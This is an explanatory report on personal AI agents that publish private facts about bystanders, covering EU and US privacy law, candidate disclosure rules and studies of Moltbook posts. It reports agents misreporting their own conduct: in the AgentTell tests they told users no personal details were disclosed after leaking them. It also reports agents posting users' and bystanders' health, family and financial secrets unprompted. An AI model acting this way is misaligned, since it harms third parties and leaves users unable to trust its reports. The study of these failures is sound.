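The main statute in the European Union is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to almost any automated use of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a person acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*, a passage in the preamble, limits the exemption to activity "with no connection to a professional or commercial activity".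 Its examples are correspondence, keeping addresses, and social networking and online activity in a personal context.

The diary of a bakery is connected to a business, so Maya almost certainly cannot use the exemption. Someone whose agent posts about family life and a vegetable garden has a better argument, but *Lindqvist* counts against it. The court held that the exemption covers only activities in the course of private or family life, and that publishing information on the internet, where it becomes "accessible to an indefinite number of people", was clearly not one of them. It made no difference that Lindqvist was a volunteer with no commercial purpose.

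The court applied the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR. *I tweet therefore I am subject to data protection law* (Van Alsenoy, 2016) describes how legislators negotiated the exemption when they replaced that directive. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted a broader exemption, and the Parliament wanted to keep it narrow. They compromised by leaving the article's wording as it was and rewriting the recital to mention social networking. The new recital can be read as protecting ordinary personal posts, but it covers online activity only within a personal context and does not withdraw the court's point about unlimited audiences. A public post by a hobbyist's agent is therefore probably still outside the exemption. The European Commission's *What does the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) govern* supports this reading, since it states that individuals must comply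 when they use personal data outside the personal sphere, for example for socio-cultural activities.

In *Lindqvist*, the court also counted people as identified if a page pointed to them "by name or by other means", so leaving out the supplier's name would not exempt the diary from the law. The court read "data concerning health" broadly enough to include an injured foot, and chemotherapy is a clearer example. European law restricts the use of health data more tightly than most other kinds.

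Once the GDPR applies, Maya needs one of the six lawful grounds in Article 6 to publish. One is consent from the person the data are about, so Maya can't consent on behalf of her sister or her supplier. Kamleitner and Mitchell criticize these provisions for assuming that each piece of data has one clear owner, when a conversation has at least two. The other grounds don't require consent, and one involves weighing Maya's legitimate interests against those of the bystander. That ground might allow her to publish an entry about a late flour delivery.

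The court found no conflict in principle between the directive and free expression. It left national courts to strike a fair balance in each case, so it did not decide whether Lindqvist deserved her fine. Courts can do this after the event with both sides present, but an agent drafting an entry for Maya has only her side.

### American law and the highly offensive disclosure

The closest American rule is a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. Its classic statement is in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 652* (1977), a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow but do not have to. Under section 652D, a person who gives publicity to someone's private life is liable if the matter

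- would be "highly offensive to a reasonable person", and
- is "not of legitimate concern to the public".

Publicity means communication to the public at large, or to so many people that the matter is substantially certain to become public knowledge. Telling one person or a small group isn't publicity, but publishing an article in a newspaper is, even if the newspaper has a small circulation. So section 652D doesn't apply if Maya gossips at the counter about the supplier. A post on an open forum very likely counts as publicity, even if hardly anyone reads it.

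The "highly offensive" requirement excludes many disclosures from liability. A court could well find a cancer diagnosis private and of no public concern, but a jury might hesitate to call "be nice about it" highly offensive. The employee's request for an advance is a borderline case. Lindqvist's sentence about her colleague's foot would almost certainly not meet the requirement, although it was enough for a fine in Sweden. American law permits many posts that European law may forbid, which matters to a developer who wants one disclosure rule for users everywhere.

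Even this limited tort may conflict with the First Amendment, because it punishes true statements. The Institute warned in 1977 that the question was unsettled. Two years earlier, in *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn*, the Supreme Court had ruled that people cannot recover damages for publicity about facts in the public record, but it left open whether they can for other private facts.

### Who is liable for an unprompted post

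Now suppose Maya never asked for a diary. Her agent is a member of a forum, a scheduled check prompts it to take part, and it writes about the supplier on its own initiative.

European regulators have made clear that organisations remain responsible when they use AI agents to handle personal data. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) addressed its guide, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), to these organisations. According to *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the guide signals that more technical autonomy does not mean less legal responsibility. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office took the same position in January 2026, according to *The Privacy Reckoning That Agentic AI Cannot Escape*, by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance.

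Authorities have mostly given individual users security advice. In February 2026 the Dutch regulator warned people not to use tools such as OpenClaw, as Hersey reported in *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner* (2026). Chinese draft guidelines from March advise individuals to run such agents on a system separate from their everyday devices, according to Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks*. This advice helps against theft, but it doesn't protect a bystander whose details the agent publishes while working normally. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner came closer to addressing that problem in March, with recommendations that included giving agents the minimum necessary access and keeping a human involved where AI decisions may significantly affect individuals, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data issued alert cautioning security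 risks* (2026). The wording doesn't limit "individuals" to users, so it could cover a decision to publish the supplier's diagnosis.

**The user.** The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data. Maya is fairly clearly the controller for the diary, because she chose the subject, the tone and the forum. She decided less about an unprompted post, but she still connected the mailbox and signed the agent up. American law is harder to apply, because section 652D concerns someone who "gives publicity" to a private matter, and a court would have to decide whether a person can do that through a post she neither requested nor saw.

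**The developer.** Under Recital 18, the household exemption does not cover companies that provide the means for processing personal data, so a user may be exempt when the agent's provider is not. This matters most for commercial agents, where the provider handles the data itself. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, and the programmers who give it away may never handle the supplier's email, though the company whose model reads the email often will. Kamleitner and Mitchell want to move responsibility away from consumers in general. The case is strong here because developers decide what an agent loads into memory before it posts and whether it has to ask first.

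**The platform.** Article 2(4) of the GDPR preserves separate European rules that limit the liability of intermediaries, including sites that host other people's material. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has long given websites broad protection for what others post. Both regimes best fit sites that only host posts. Moltbook's joining instructions told agents to come back every few hours and fetch new instructions, so the forum took some part in producing the posts. A European court might treat such a forum as a joint controller with the user. The supplier could then pursue the forum as well as Maya, whom the supplier may not want to sue over a post she never read.

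## What an agent may say: candidate disclosure rules and hard cases

A court decides who answers for a post after the post has done its damage. An agent needs a rule that it can apply to a draft. Five candidates are worth comparing, and each completes the sentence "The agent may publish a fact about a bystander only if ...":

- the user could lawfully publish it (the user rule)
- the bystander has agreed to its publication (the consent rule)
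- anyone can already find it in public (the already-public rule)
- the post would fail in its purpose without it (the purpose rule)
- the norms of the source setting allow its publication (the source rule)

The user rule suits the idea of an agent as a tool. Maya's agent could publish for her anything she could lawfully publish herself, and its developer would not have to decide what is decent. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, which launched a line of always-on agents in September 2026, calls them "an extension of you" in a heading, and few people expect an extension of themselves to follow stricter moral standards than they do. The word "lawfully" matters because an agent allowed to publish whatever Maya could *properly* publish would still have to work out what was proper.

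The consent rule gives the decision to the person with the most to lose, who usually also knows the most about the risks. Maya's sister, for instance, may know that her employer is about to decide on her promotion. Anyone can check afterwards whether the agent followed the rule by finding out whether the sister agreed.

An agent can apply the already-public rule with a web search, and repeating what anyone can read often does little further harm.

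The case for the purpose rule is that a post can usually serve its purpose without the private detail, as the diary can without mentioning the chemotherapy. European data protection law has a similar principle, called data minimisation. In the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) similarly tells agents to tailor their actions narrowly to the objective and keep any other effects small.

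The source rule comes from contextual integrity. It holds the agent to the understanding, spoken or not, under which someone told the user the information, and so protects people's reasons for confiding in each other.

### The rules applied to Maya's diary

The table below applies each rule to the five items in Maya's files. It assumes that nobody has given consent and that the diary exists to tell customers what happened at the bakery that week. The last column gives a judgment of the best answer, all things considered.

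| Item | User rule | Consent rule | Already-public rule | Purpose rule | Source rule | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister's pregnancy | US: probably yes. EU: no | No | No | No | No | Leave it out |
| Supplier's cancer | US: perhaps. EU: no | No | No | No | Unclear | Say only that the flour is late |
| Employee's request for an advance | US: probably yes. EU: probably no | No | No | No | No | Leave it out |
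| Customer's public review | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Include it |
| Landlord's threat | Probably yes | No | No | Depends on the entry | Unclear | Ask Maya |

The user rule allows more disclosure in America than in Europe because the American privacy tort covers only highly offensive disclosures. Yet the sister has the same reasons in both places for wanting the agent to stay silent.

The consent rule gives the wrong answer for the last two items. The customer wrote the review for people to read, and the landlord will never agree to let anyone publish his threat. Asking for consent can also do harm. If Maya's software asks the supplier whether it may publish their diagnosis, the supplier will learn that the software has read about it, which may itself be upsetting.

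Under the already-public rule, an agent could never be the first to report anything about anyone, so the rule again protects the landlord. The rule is also too loose, because it lets agents repeat leaked information. If a cousin's agent posts the pregnancy on Monday, Maya's agent may repeat it on Tuesday. OpenAI's Model Spec avoids this mistake by keeping private information off limits to the model even when it is available somewhere online.

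The purpose rule gives no bad answers in the table, but partly because the purpose assumed there is modest. Maya asked for a diary that was frank and a little funny. A frank entry about the cost of employing people might "need" the request for an advance, and the words "be nice about it" in the draft make little sense unless readers know about the chemotherapy. Whoever describes the purpose controls the result, and for an automatic post that may be the agent itself. A strict version of the rule would exclude too much, including the barista's joke about the oven, which no entry really needs.

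The source rule works well for the pregnancy and the advance. It is unclear how it applies to the supplier's email, which set no conditions, or to the landlord's message, which is private correspondence but hardly a confidence. The rule also carries over any unjust norm, such as silence about pay.

No single rule is enough, then, but the source rule is a good place to start. The purpose rule can help when the source setting leaves doubt about whether to disclose. The law limits what either rule can permit, and consent can lift a restriction. Public availability counts in favor of disclosure if the bystander, or someone with the authority to do so, made the fact public.

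The agent should ask Maya before it mentions the landlord's threat in public. She may want the whole town to know, or she may be about to negotiate with him or go to the police, and a public accusation could spoil either plan.

### Naming someone who has done wrong

Suppose a user left a violent partner two years ago and now wants to write about it and name him. He will not consent, no court has convicted him, and his family's norm is to keep such things private. The consent, already-public and source rules would all protect him from being named. Nissenbaum's theory avoids this bad result only at its second step, where an evaluator can reject a norm of silence that protects violent people. If the user has decided to name him, the agent should help. It may first point out the risks, such as retaliation, a defamation suit, or readers working out who the couple's children are.

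The same sentence would be a terrible mistake if the agent posted it unprompted. The survivor may have told nobody, or may have moved without the abuser knowing where. None of the five rules separates these two cases, because each depends on the fact and the people involved but not on who chose to publish it.

The purpose rule works rather well for a warning about a fraudulent trader, which is useless without the trader's name. If a builder took a user's deposit and vanished, the post needs the name of the business, the date and the amount, but not the builder's home address or the divorce he mentioned in an email. The agent should also write what happened ("he took $2,000 on March 3 and has not come back") and avoid calling him a fraudster, since it has only the user's side. OpenAI's Model Spec lists, among the errors agents may make, sharing inaccurate, damaging information about a person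 that social media may then amplify.

Public officials have little claim to privacy in how they use their office. If a councillor emails Maya and offers to speed up her building permit in exchange for free catering, voters have good reason to know. American privacy law makes an exception for matters of legitimate public concern, but under the already-public rule an agent would have to withhold the email because it isn't public yet. If the same email mentions the councillor's husband's illness, that part should stay private. OpenAI draws a similar line in an example where the model gives out a mayor's office number but not her personal cell phone number. An accusation of corruption is still serious, so an agent that finds the email should show it to Maya and let her decide.

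### The dead and the very young

A dead person cannot consent, so the consent rule either bans every obituary or doesn't apply to the dead. The GDPR does not cover the dead either, but information about them may still affect living people. If a user writes that their father died of Huntington's disease, which is hereditary, readers learn that each of his children had a 50% chance of inheriting it. The user's brother may have chosen not to take the test, and may not want his employer to wonder whether he inherited the disease. The user has a strong claim to write about losing a parent, and an agent should not interfere. But the agent should ask the user before it names the disease in a post on its own initiative.

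A post about a small child may still be online after the parent's authority to consent to it has ended. A story about a four-year-old's tantrum is charming now but could embarrass the child if classmates find it in ten years. An agent can reduce this risk by leaving out a child's name, school, health and embarrassing moments unless the user has specifically chosen to include them. The user cannot consent for other people's children, who will come up often because a parent's mailbox is full of messages from schools, teams and other parents.

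### People the post does not name

Leaving out a name protects someone only if enough other people fit the description. For a rough estimate, one can multiply the size of the group by the share of people who fit each detail:

```
expected matches = N × p1 × p2 × p3 × ...
```

Suppose Maya's town has 6,000 adults and the diary describes a regular customer as a woman (1 in 2), in her thirties (1 in 6), a nurse (1 in 50) and the mother of twins (1 in 40). These shares are invented, but the arithmetic is typical:

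```
woman in her thirties      6,000 × 1/2 × 1/6  = 500
... who is a nurse           500 × 1/50       =  10
... and has twins             10 × 1/40       =   0.25
```

About ten people fit the first three details, which gives the customer some cover. With the twins, the expected number falls to a quarter of a person. Since the customer does exist, she is probably the only one. (The formula assumes that the details are independent. In fact most nurses are women, so the true count would be somewhat higher.)

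The details can be spread across several posts. If the diary mentions the nurse in March and the twins in June, checking the June draft alone won't reveal the problem, so the agent has to compare each draft with everything it has already published. It also has to allow for what particular readers already know. The customer's manager at the hospital starts with far fewer than 6,000 candidates and may need only one detail to identify the customer.

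A description can harm people even when it doesn't identify anyone. If the diary mentions that one of Maya's three employees asked for an advance, the two who never asked come under suspicion as well.

In a small community, it is often easier to hide a fact about someone, such as the town's only flour supplier, than to hide who they are. Software could help find such problems. In a report on a privacy hackathon, OpenAI (2026) describes a proposal called Ghost, a program on the user's device that would warn users what others might infer from a post before they publish it. To protect bystanders, such a tool would have to check what the draft might reveal about everyone in it, as well as the user.

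### Refusals that give the answer away

Suppose a reader of the diary asks in a comment whether Maya's sister is pregnant. If the agent would answer "no" when she isn't, the reader can infer from "I can't discuss that" that she is.

Bayes' theorem shows how much a refusal reveals. Let *q* be the probability of a pregnancy in the reader's mind before asking, and *r* the probability that the agent would refuse to answer if the sister were not pregnant. Assume that it always refuses if she is. Then:

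```
P(pregnant | refusal) = q / (q + (1 − q) × r)
```

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that someone is pregnant. If the agent refuses to answer only when the person is pregnant, a refusal raises the reader's estimate to 100%. If the agent always refuses when the person is pregnant and also refuses one time in ten when they aren't, a refusal raises the estimate to about 34%. The estimate stays at 5% only if the agent refuses every time.

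The agent therefore needs a standing policy, such as not discussing the private lives of Maya's family, and must follow it even when there is nothing to hide. Government agencies do the same when they "neither confirm nor deny" something. Maya loses some harmless conversation under this policy. A flat "no" would keep the secret for now, but it would be a lie. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists honesty among the five values around which the company reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. Lying would also make the agent less credible, because after the sister announced her pregnancy, nobody who remembered the exchange would believe its next denial.

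Omissions in a post can have the same effect. "Our supplier is away for reasons I can't share" is worse than saying nothing about the supplier, because readers learn that there is something to find out.

### Should an agent be more careful than a gossip?

Maya might easily mention the supplier's chemotherapy to a customer at the counter, and few people would think badly of her for it, so it may seem odd to hold her software to a stricter standard.

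One reason to do so is scale. Privacy International worries that agents could share people's data "at unprecedented levels". If a million agents each posted once a week and one post in 1,000 contained a leak, there would be about 1,000 leaks a week. Many would be similar, because agents that run on the same model are likely to misjudge the same kinds of case. On the other hand, a developer can correct all of those agents at once by correcting the model, which isn't possible with people who gossip.

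Agents also lack much of what people know about each other. Maya knows that her sister lost a pregnancy last year, that the supplier hates to be pitied, and that the customer at the counter is the supplier's cousin. She has probably never written any of this down, so an agent that has read every message in her mailbox can still miss the reason she would have kept quiet.

An agent is also harder to hold accountable than a person who gossips. People stop confiding in a gossip, and most gossips learn from that, but an agent has no friendships to lose. The sister will blame Maya, who did not write the sentence and may not have read it.

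The user's autonomy is a reason against refusing. If Maya has read the line about chemotherapy and wants to keep it, an agent that refuses to post it only leads her to write the post herself. The supplier gains almost nothing, and Maya has a tool that lectures her. She may also be right to keep the line, since she knows the people and the agent doesn't. Training a model to withhold too much also has drawbacks.

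A personal agent is better compared to a human assistant than to a gossip. A secretary who repeats something from the boss's mail does more wrong than a friend who repeats the same thing, because the secretary saw the mail only to do a job, and an agent is in much the same position. An agent should also find a stricter standard easier to meet than a person would, because it does not get drunk or bored and can reread the original email before every post.

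The agent's strictness should therefore depend mainly on who chose the sentence. When the agent picks the material, it should meet the secretary's standard. When Maya has read a sentence and wants it published, the agent should raise any objection once and then normally do as she asks, because she knows the supplier and will have to answer for the decision.

### What OpenAI's published rules cover

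The Model Spec ranks its instructions by authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root-level rule, but users and developers can change many of the defaults below that level. "Protect people's privacy", a root-level section in the 2025 edition, forbids the model to respond to requests for private or sensitive information about people. What counts as private depends partly on context. Besides the mayor's phone numbers, the examples include a list of real estate agents in Plano, Texas, which the model should supply, and the home addresses and Social Security numbers of a company's employees, which it should withhold.

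In all of these examples, somebody asks the model for information about other people. Maya's agent volunteered the information about the supplier's health, so the section's wording does not cover the draft, although its spirit probably does.

In another section, OpenAI says that a model should comply when users ask it to translate, summarise or reformat sensitive material that they have supplied. In its example, the model turns an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that users already have the material, so reformatting it adds little risk, and it tells the model to assume that they had the right to provide it. This makes sense for a spreadsheet that goes back to the user, but not for a public post, whose readers do not already have the material. The exception is also limited to content that the user has included directly, and it applies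 to information, not actions. An agent that fetched an email from a mailbox and published part of it would seem to fail both conditions.

OpenAI's general rules for agents are more relevant to unprompted posts. An agent must stay within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user and must minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. Side effects include sending emails and modifying external documents, and agents should prefer methods that disrupt non-users as little as possible. A public post is hard to reverse, so an agent following these rules would hesitate to post about the chemotherapy. But the agent and user set the scope between them, and the supplier has no say in it.

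OpenAI has revised the document several times since then. Its *Model Release Notes* for the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to the privacy section. The current edition, dated October 29, 2026, has more relevant changes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous edition and found that OpenAI's explanation of the purpose of root-level rules now emphasises "exposing private personal information". This wording fits an unprompted post much better, because an agent can expose information without anyone requesting it.

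Several new pages also cover how a model should use what it knows about a person. Mowshowitz summarises them as advice to adapt to the user's history without overgeneralising or revealing private information. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, notes that they cover memories, earlier conversations and context from tools, which a personal agent uses to read its user's mail. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a new default on following relevant social norms, which seems a little like the source rule.

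In the other direction, OpenAI moved the instruction on side effects from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though users may have had much the same power before. Maya can therefore switch off the rule most likely to make her agent pause before an irreversible post, and the supplier whom the rule would have protected will never know.

OpenAI treats the Model Spec as a target, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models do not yet fully follow it, partly because training cannot cover every situation. In OpenAI's tests, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures average over the whole document, so they give little idea of how often a model would mention a supplier's illness in a diary.

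The Model Spec also describes only the model, while a product has other layers. OpenAI's dots, for instance, let users write their own rules and include a separate check before the agent acts. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes these measures as ways to "help protect your information", but much of the information in a user's mailbox is about other people.

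### A procedure for checking a draft

An agent could combine the rules as follows. It would go through the steps for every draft before posting.

1. **Find the people.** List everyone whom a reader could identify from the draft, the user's profile and earlier posts together. Include people whom the draft only implies, such as the father of the sister's baby.
2. **Identify the source setting.** For each fact about these people, go back to the original message, because a note in the agent's memory may have lost the conditions. If the agent cannot trace a fact, it should assume that someone told it to the user in confidence. A fact that the bystander has published is open, but a fact that somebody else leaked is not.
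3. **Check the audience.** Everyone can read a public post, so consider the reader whose knowledge could hurt the bystander most, perhaps an employer, a former partner or a bank.
4. **Ask whether the post needs the detail.** Delete it and reread the post. This test is for facts that raised a doubt at the second or third step. If the agent applied it to everything, the diary would lose all its jokes and passing kindnesses.
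5. **Choose what to do.** The agent has five options:
   - Include the detail if the source setting allows publication and no likely reader could use it to do the bystander serious harm.
   - Generalise if the post needs the event but can do without the private part.
   - Omit the detail if the post works without it, or if even a vague version would point to the secret.
   - Ask the user if the post needs a detail that the source setting restricts or leaves unclear, or if the post accuses someone. Show the user the exact sentence, where the information came from and a safer version. If the user does not reply, publish without the detail.
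   - Decline, even if the user insists, when publication would put someone in serious danger, as with the new address of a former partner who has fled. Word the refusal in the same way whatever the facts are.

The agent should ask the user for confirmation only when it has to. OpenAI warns in the Model Spec that people who must confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything, and a user with that habit would also approve disclosing someone's chemotherapy.

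An agent would probably fail most often at the second step. This step depends on records that many agents do not keep, and on a sense of what people expect when they write to a customer or a sister. If an agent treats facts whose source it cannot trace as confidential, it limits the harm, but it will sometimes withhold things that were fine to publish.

In Maya's Sunday draft, the agent finds a mention of the supplier, whom everyone in town can identify. It traces the diagnosis to Monday's email, a private explanation to a customer that did not mention publication. The supplier's other customers may read the diary and take their orders elsewhere. The news about the bread is complete without the diagnosis, so the agent generalises: "No rye till Thursday. Our flour is running late, sorry." It leaves out the pregnancy and the advance, links to the customer's review, and privately asks Maya whether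 she wants to write about her landlord.

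## What agents have disclosed on public forums

Maya's careful agent is a made-up example, but real agents posted on Moltbook for weeks without any procedure like that, and researchers have since counted some of what they disclosed. Almost all of these counts cover the users' own secrets. The main studies barely measure what agents publish about bystanders, so the evidence on that comes mostly from categories and examples that researchers collected for other reasons.

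### What agents on Moltbook revealed about their users

The fullest count of disclosures covers the same 10,659 agents whose style Luo and colleagues compared with their users' writing on X. The researchers used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, as a judge model to check each of the agents' 44,588 posts for leaks. The judge received one post at a time, cut off at 2,000 characters, with no other information about the agent or the user. It decided whether the post disclosed personal or sensitive information about the user, assigned any disclosure to one or more of six categories, and rated its confidence. The researchers instructed it to answer no when in doubt. They then removed any category that already appeared in the agent's public self-description.

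The judge flagged 9,601 posts, and two of the researchers checked 600 of them by hand. They found that 12.0% of the high-confidence flags were wrong, compared with 41.1% of the medium-confidence ones. They also read 361 posts that the judge had passed and found six disclosures. An auditor can use these error rates to correct the totals. The researchers kept only the high-confidence flags for their main results, which left 6,220 posts (14.0% of the total) by 3,685 agents (34.6% of agents).

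| What the post revealed about the user | Posts | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Job or employer | 4,699 | 27.3% |
| Location | 1,689 | 12.1% |
| Relationships | 800 | 6.1% |
| Money | 756 | 4.0% |
| Habits and routines | 644 | 4.6% |
| Health | 151 | 1.0% |

A post can count in several rows. Three-quarters of the posts that disclosed something mentioned the user's work, often in ways that few people would mind. In one published example, an agent said it helps its user with Android development. In much worse posts, one agent named its user and listed his illnesses and his withdrawal from a prescription drug, and another described its user as barely able to feed his family.

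These figures cover only the forum's first six days, in which the typical agent in the sample posted twice. Among agents with at least five posts, 47.9% had disclosed something. The share would probably be higher for agents that post every week for a year, because each post is another chance to disclose something. The first users also came largely from cryptocurrency, AI and software, and agents with a different set of users might talk less about work and more about family.

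### Bystanders in the same posts

The judge was instructed to flag information only about "the HUMAN OWNER". Partners, children and other relatives count in the "relational" category, but only as facts about the user. The 800 relational posts are therefore the nearest available measure for bystanders, though not a close one. A post that says only that the user has two children would count, but a post about a colleague's drinking or a client's divorce would not, because it reveals nothing about the user. If this judge had read Maya's diary, it might have flagged her sister's pregnancy as news about Maya's family, but under its instructions it should not have flagged the supplier's chemotherapy.

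Posts in the other categories also mention bystanders. The researchers' example of a financial disclosure includes claims that the user's family stole his inheritance and that squatters took his rental properties. The post is categorized as a disclosure about the user's money, but it also accuses several other people of serious wrongdoing. Anyone who knows the family could identify the relatives.

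A user's secrets can be closely connected to a bystander's interests. In the relational example, the agent repeats its user's rants about how loudly their partner breathes, along with the user's admission that they sometimes fantasize about living alone. The admission is the user's secret, but revealing it would probably hurt the partner most.

In the clearest case, a user had written only nine posts on X, mostly about technology, but their agent revealed their legal and financial crisis on Moltbook, along with their child's medical condition. The child had no say in this and may not be old enough to understand it.

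The 6.1% figure could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of how many agents disclosed something about a bystander. Finding out would require asking different questions about the same kind of posts. That should be fairly easy, because Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) released a collection of 1.3 million Moltbook posts with *Form Without Function*.

### Did users want this published?

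Some users may have told their agents to share these things. *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares a Moltbook agent to a "programmable persona", because a person writes the files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules. Luo and colleagues could not see those files, so they looked for indirect signs that the disclosures were unintended.

The tone of the posts was one sign that users had not ordered some of the disclosures. A second model classified 51.4% of the disclosing posts as positive, 36.9% as negative, 10.5% as mocking and 1.2% as neutral. The researchers reason that users who ordered a disclosure would want it worded kindly or neutrally, so users probably did not order the negative and mocking posts.

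This is weak evidence. The model classified whole posts, so an agent that mentioned its user's job while complaining about a software bug could count as negative. Some users also enjoy being teased. Only 1.2% of posts were labeled neutral, although most mentioned somebody's work, which suggests that the model rarely assigned that label.

The other sign comes from three users, including the parent of the sick child, who had each posted fewer than ten times on X. Their agents revealed illnesses, unemployment or legal trouble that appeared nowhere in those posts. It is unlikely that all three wanted this published. However, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the users may have shared the information on other sites or written it into a private configuration file, or that the agents may have made it up. Even an invented illness would be harmful if readers believed that a real child had it.

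The filter for public self-descriptions also has a problem. The researchers assume the user chose to make everything in the description public, but they explain that the agent writes this text itself when it registers. If an agent revealed its user's employer there, the filter would exclude later posts about the employer from the count.

Evidence on whether users intended their agents' disclosures is limited. Intent matters less for bystanders than for users, since a child's diagnosis becomes public whether or not the parent meant to publish it.

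An agent may never tell its user about a disclosure the user did not want. *AgentTell* (2026) describes tests of agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions in which an agent leaked something, its final message told the user that it had disclosed no personal details. Many of the leaks were indirect. For example, an agent reveals its user's religion by picking the registration route for one congregation. A model might not recognise that choice as a disclosure, whereas a forum post is usually more explicit. Still, Maya should not rely on her agent's assurance that this week's diary contained nothing private.

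### Do agents that resemble their users disclose more?

Luo and colleagues also asked whether the agents that wrote most like their users were the most likely to disclose something. They put their 43 measures on a common scale and treated each person's scores, and each agent's, as a list of 43 numbers. The resemblance between a user and an agent is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

```
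resemblance = (user · agent) / (|user| × |agent|)
```

A value of 1 means the two have the same pattern of high and low scores, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated. The average was 0.070, with a standard deviation of 0.253.

Agents with resemblance one standard deviation higher were 1.32 percentage points more likely to have disclosed something, after adjusting for how much they wrote, how often they mentioned their humans and several other factors. For an agent at the average of 34.6%, that would be an increase to about 36%. The difference was larger, at 3.40 points, among users with ten posts on X, the most the researchers collected, possibly because a longer sample gives a better picture of someone's style.

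The link held up in most of the researchers' checks. They redrew the judge's labels at random 1,000 times, using the error rates from the hand-checking, and the link stayed positive every time. They also removed 2,142 accounts with irregular posting times, in case people were writing some of the posts themselves. The estimate then barely changed with the statistical controls, but without them it fell by about half and could have been due to chance.

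Luo and colleagues suggest that everyday use leads to both the resemblance and the disclosures. That is plausible, but disclosure could also produce resemblance. An agent that mentions its user's job as a cryptocurrency trader will use words about trading, and so will the user on X. Either way, a difference of 1.32 points is too small to use for deciding which agents to watch.

### Searches for email addresses and passwords

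Zerhoudi and colleagues searched Moltbook's first 40 days, about 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, for text with a recognisable format, such as email addresses and credit card numbers. They found 1,237 distinct email addresses, which appeared 7,944 times in total. They could not determine how many were genuine, and they do not report whose they were. Some may belong to bystanders, but others could be users' own addresses, company contacts or made-up examples. They also found 204 strings that looked like credit card numbers, but could not confirm that any were real.

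*The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that 12 days of posts and comments contained access keys for online services, password-like strings and the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. Such leaks can be expensive, but usually for the user rather than for other people.

This method finds only secrets with a fixed format. A pattern search would catch the supplier's email address if Maya's agent published it, but would miss "having chemo", the sister's pregnancy and the employee's request for an advance. The searches are good evidence that agents post contact details and passwords in public, but they provide almost no evidence about the disclosures that would trouble most bystanders.

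Moltbook's instruction files had long encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents largely ignored this advice until it became a step in the checklist they ran on a schedule. Around March 1, the site also added a checklist instruction not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. The researchers had only four days of data after that change, and the site had also redesigned the rest of the checklist. Even so, an instruction about bystanders' privacy may have little effect in a background document and more as a required step before posting.

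### A simulated forum with known secrets

On Moltbook, researchers cannot check whether a disclosure is true or what else the agent knew. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, avoided this problem by building their own forum. They took the personalities of 2,533 agents from introductions posted on Moltbook and gave each agent an invented user with a profile of about 97 facts, covering health, money, work, relationships and other parts of life. The profile was in the agent's instructions whenever it visited the forum, much as an OpenClaw agent might have its notes on the user loaded when it posts.

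The agents ran on three OpenAI models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, in roughly equal numbers. They could browse, search, post, reply, vote and keep notes. Over 25 simulated days they wrote 29,945 posts and 81,264 replies, 111,209 items in all. A judge model compared each item with its author's profile and found that about 2,500 of them (2.2%) revealed something from that profile.

This is far below the 14.0% that Luo and colleagues found on Moltbook, but the two figures aren't comparable because the judges had different instructions and the agents ran on different models. Moltbook agents also had real work to talk about, and most of their disclosures concerned their users' jobs, while the simulated agents did nothing for their users except visit a forum.

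Even 2.2% may be too high, because the judge saw each item without its thread and had to decide only whether the text revealed something, which is easier than deciding whether the disclosure was wrong in that setting. Priyanshu and colleagues describe their counts as an upper bound for similar reasons. Leak rates ranged from under 2% in communities about agent memory and tools to over 16% in the community for introductions, where agents are largely expected to mention their humans. Basic identity details were the most common type of leak, appearing in 1,496 items. The 767 items that touched on mental health are harder to dismiss as appropriate to their setting.

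The profiles describe the user's relationships, so some of these leaks presumably involved relatives or partners. But the judge recorded only the kind of information in each item, not whom else it concerned. The study therefore has no figure for bystanders either, although the researchers wrote every profile and could have marked the facts about other people in advance.

### Leaks that follow other leaks

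Priyanshu and colleagues' best-known finding is that one disclosure seems to prompt another. Replies leaked something 12.8% of the time when the previous reply had leaked, and 1.6% of the time when it had not. The overall rate was 1.8%. The abstract gives an eightfold increase, which matches the first two percentages, but the introduction gives 5.1 times without explaining the difference.

Leaks may well cluster partly because agents copy each other, since language models pick up the style and content of whatever text they are given. But leaks would also cluster if no agent had ever read another's reply, because some topics invite more personal replies than others. A thread that asks agents to introduce themselves will attract many personal replies, while a thread about memory software will attract hardly any. Separating the effect of copying from that of topic would require comparing replies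 within the same community or, better, the same thread.

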